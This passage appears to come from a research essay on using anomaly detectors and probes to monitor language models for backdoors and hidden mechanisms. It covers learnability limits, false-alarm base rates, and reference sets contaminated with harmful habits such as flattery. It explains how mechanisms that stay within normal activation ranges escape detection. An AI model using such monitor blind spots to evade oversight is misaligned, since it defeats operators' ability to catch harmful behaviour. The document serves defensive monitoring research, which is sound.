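The last row is the most impressive, because the best other method reached only 0.761. But the hostile reply was always the same short phrase, which anyone reading the output would have noticed. The score depends on the model's own answer, so part of the success may come from how different that phrase is from a normal reply.

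A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem because the model answers only "True" or "False", whether the character is Alice or Bob. The method separated the two characters perfectly. However, this version of the method compares all the test cases with each other, so it cannot flag cases one at a time as they arrive. The test questions were also no harder than the reference questions, so the test left out the shift from easy to hard that made the original test demanding.

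The method's theoretical justification also fits backdoors better than some other anomalies. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers, since otherwise it would damage those answers. They confirmed this in a network with about 12,500 weights. The 208 directions that mattered most to the reference data accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on ordinary images, but reaching the same share on images with the trigger took 1,605 directions. The invoice agent may not fit this pattern, because weight changes might affect its payment splitting and its ordinary work in the same way.

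The method also requires a lot of compute. It took about 26 seconds per case on Llama 8B, so a million responses would occupy one high-end graphics processor for about 300 days. The researchers therefore suggest running a detector that needs less compute first and applying their method only to the cases it flags.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

These detectors may fail because researchers have not yet found a good enough method, but some limits apply to every method. Machine learning researchers call the general problem out-of-distribution detection. An algorithm learns from familiar data alone and must then flag data from any other source. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as learnable if, given enough familiar data, a single algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination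 of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

Detecting unfamiliar activity is provably not learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data is allowed, because the two can overlap. In a one-dimensional example, familiar activations are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 3. If 10% of cases are unfamiliar, the best rule flags values above 2 and gets 5% of cases wrong. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule flags values above 1 and also gets 5% wrong. Using either rule in the other situation gets 45% wrong. The familiar data are identical in both situations, so an algorithm that learns only from them cannot determine which rule to use.

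Fang and colleagues show that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the set of available detectors meets three conditions: at least one detector flags each possible input, there is no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept, and the set has limited flexibility in a technical sense. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have this limited flexibility. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar limits for AUROC, so having to choose a threshold is not the only source of the difficulty.

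Detection is still possible under stronger assumptions, for example if there are finitely many possible inputs, none is both familiar and unfamiliar, and the detector can draw almost any boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Stored activations meet the first condition because they have limited precision. But a layer of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible activations, so no reference set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

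If only finitely many familiar distributions can occur, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule does almost as well as possible on both the familiar data and every kind of unfamiliar data that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues also expect detection to work for images whose content and style clearly differ from the familiar ones. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which fits the mixed results on quirky models.

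Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic about practical cases, although they also strengthen one negative result. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data does not guarantee learnability, even with no limit on the detector's flexibility and no fixed limit on how much data it may need. Any finite reference set has gaps between its examples, and a new case in a gap could be either familiar or unfamiliar. But detection is learnable if familiar and unfamiliar data are always more than some known distance apart, because a detector can then accept anything within that distance of a reference example and flag the rest. Without a minimum gap, detection is still learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and at least one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution.

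An operator has to justify such an assumption with other knowledge, because the reference set contains no unfamiliar cases to measure a gap against. The gap must also exist in the activity the detector reads. A mechanism that keeps activations in their usual range leaves no gap there, but it may leave one in another measurement, such as the response to weight changes.

### Harmless novelty

Even perfect detection of unfamiliar activity doesn't show whether that activity is harmful. In one benchmark, Keenan and colleagues used a version of their method to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was 0.865 when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones and 0.904 when they differed more, slightly below the best existing method. None of the unfamiliar images were dangerous, so an operator looking for harm would count every correct detection as a false alarm.

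Harmless changes in the data can also hide the difference a detector is meant to find. In the 2025 quirky test, over 99% of correct answers in the science data were, by accident, "true" in the reference set but "false" in the test set, so Alice's test cases looked unfamiliar too. Detectors on Mistral averaged an AUROC of 0.524 on this task, although Alice's and Bob's activations differed clearly. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the change in answers may partly explain the low score. The city population task had a similar change, yet detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909, so such a change does not always prevent detection.

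A detector may have a high AUROC and still flag harmless questions. If nearly all reference cases have distances below 3, Alice's hard questions have distances from 6 to 8, and Bob's from 9 to 12, then the AUROC for Bob against Alice is a perfect 1.0. But a threshold of 3, chosen from the reference set, would flag every hard question from both of them. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult when harmless hard questions differ from the reference set.

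### Harm in the reference set

Conversely, the detector can miss harmful activity that is already in the reference set, because it treats that activity as normal. Keenan and colleagues tested this with an image model and a reference set of 2,500 images. When 5% of the reference images contained the target trigger, the AUROC of the basic method fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and that of a version that compared images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Including images with a different trigger made almost no difference, presumably because they activated a different mechanism.

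This suggests that methods that average over many examples can tolerate occasional mistakes in a reference set. A detector that relies on the single most similar reference example could fail because of one mistake. The test also went only up to 5%, and some unwanted habits are more common than that. If a model flatters users in a third of last month's conversations and the operator uses those conversations as the reference set, a detector is unlikely to flag flattery.

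Checking answers does not solve this, because reviewers also have to trust the process that produced each answer. Bob's rule of looking for positive words gives the right answer on many reviews, so accepting every case with a correct answer would let some of Bob's cases into the reference set. The quirky experiments avoided this only because the researchers knew which character each prompt named.

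A narrow reference set therefore causes false alarms on much ordinary activity, while a broad one can make the detector miss real anomalies, even if every example in the set is harmless. In the two-dimensional example, adding varied examples might raise the second variance from 0.01 to 1. A shift of 0.5 along that axis would then be 0.5 standard deviations from the mean instead of 5, and the detector would no longer flag it.

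### Rare cases and many alarms

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if relevant cases are rare. If 100 cases in a million are relevant, a detector that catches 99% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the others will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not relevant | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
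| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real. Reviewers would need about 840 hours to read them all at five minutes each. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real.

The detector is still useful, since a flagged case is about 100 times as likely to be relevant as a random one. A second detector with the same error rates and independent errors would narrow the alarms to about 98 real and 100 false ones. At 26 seconds per case, applying the influence method to all 10,098 alarms would take about 73 hours on one processor. However, the two detectors' errors may not be independent, because a new but harmless case could look unfamiliar to both. Keenan and colleagues leave to future work the question of how independent their method is from activation-based detectors.

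The detector may also miss far more than the one case in the table. If half of the relevant cases came from a mechanism that stays in the usual range, the detector would miss about 50. An operator may not be able to discover this, because calculating a model's performance is often impossible without labels from deployment (Mougan Navarro, 2025, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*).

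### When everything is unfamiliar

If a company builds a reference set from English billing questions and then uses the model for medical advice in German, the detector may flag almost every case. Those alarms are correct, because the new cases differ from anything people have checked. The operator then has a reason to stop relying on the earlier tests, much as a low coverage score is a reason to withhold a transferred probe. But the alarms no longer help reviewers decide which cases to read first.

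The operator could raise the threshold until the number of alarms is manageable. Keenan and colleagues mention the option of a threshold that adapts to the scores of recent cases. If it always flags the most unusual 1%, reviewers get a steady workload, but the alarm rate no longer shows that conditions have changed. Such a threshold would also treat harmful activity as normal if it were common in the new deployment.

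A safer option is to have people check a sample of the new cases and add the acceptable ones to the reference set. Until then, the operator could limit what the model can do or require human approval. The review takes time and works only if the reviewers can recognise harm in the new setting. German-speaking doctors could check the medical advice, but they might not notice that the model had reached good advice by a method that would fail on other patients.

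### The meaning of silence

Adding an anomaly detector to a probe bank makes sufficiency easier to achieve. With distance d and threshold t, the combined system is sufficient if

for every h in H(R, C), either d(h) > t or there is some i with sᵢ(h) > τᵢ

With the detector, an operator does not need probes for relevant states that are far from the reference set. The operator would still have to show that no relevant state is close to the reference set and also leaves every probe below its threshold. The absence of a flag from the detector cannot show this, just as low scores cannot show that a probe bank is sufficient.

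An alarm from the detector means that a case differs, on one particular measure, from the conditions in which the probes were checked, so their measured error rates may not apply to it. If there is no alarm, the case resembles the reference set on that measure, which gives the operator some reason to expect the usual error rates. The model could still be running a relevant computation that no probe detects.
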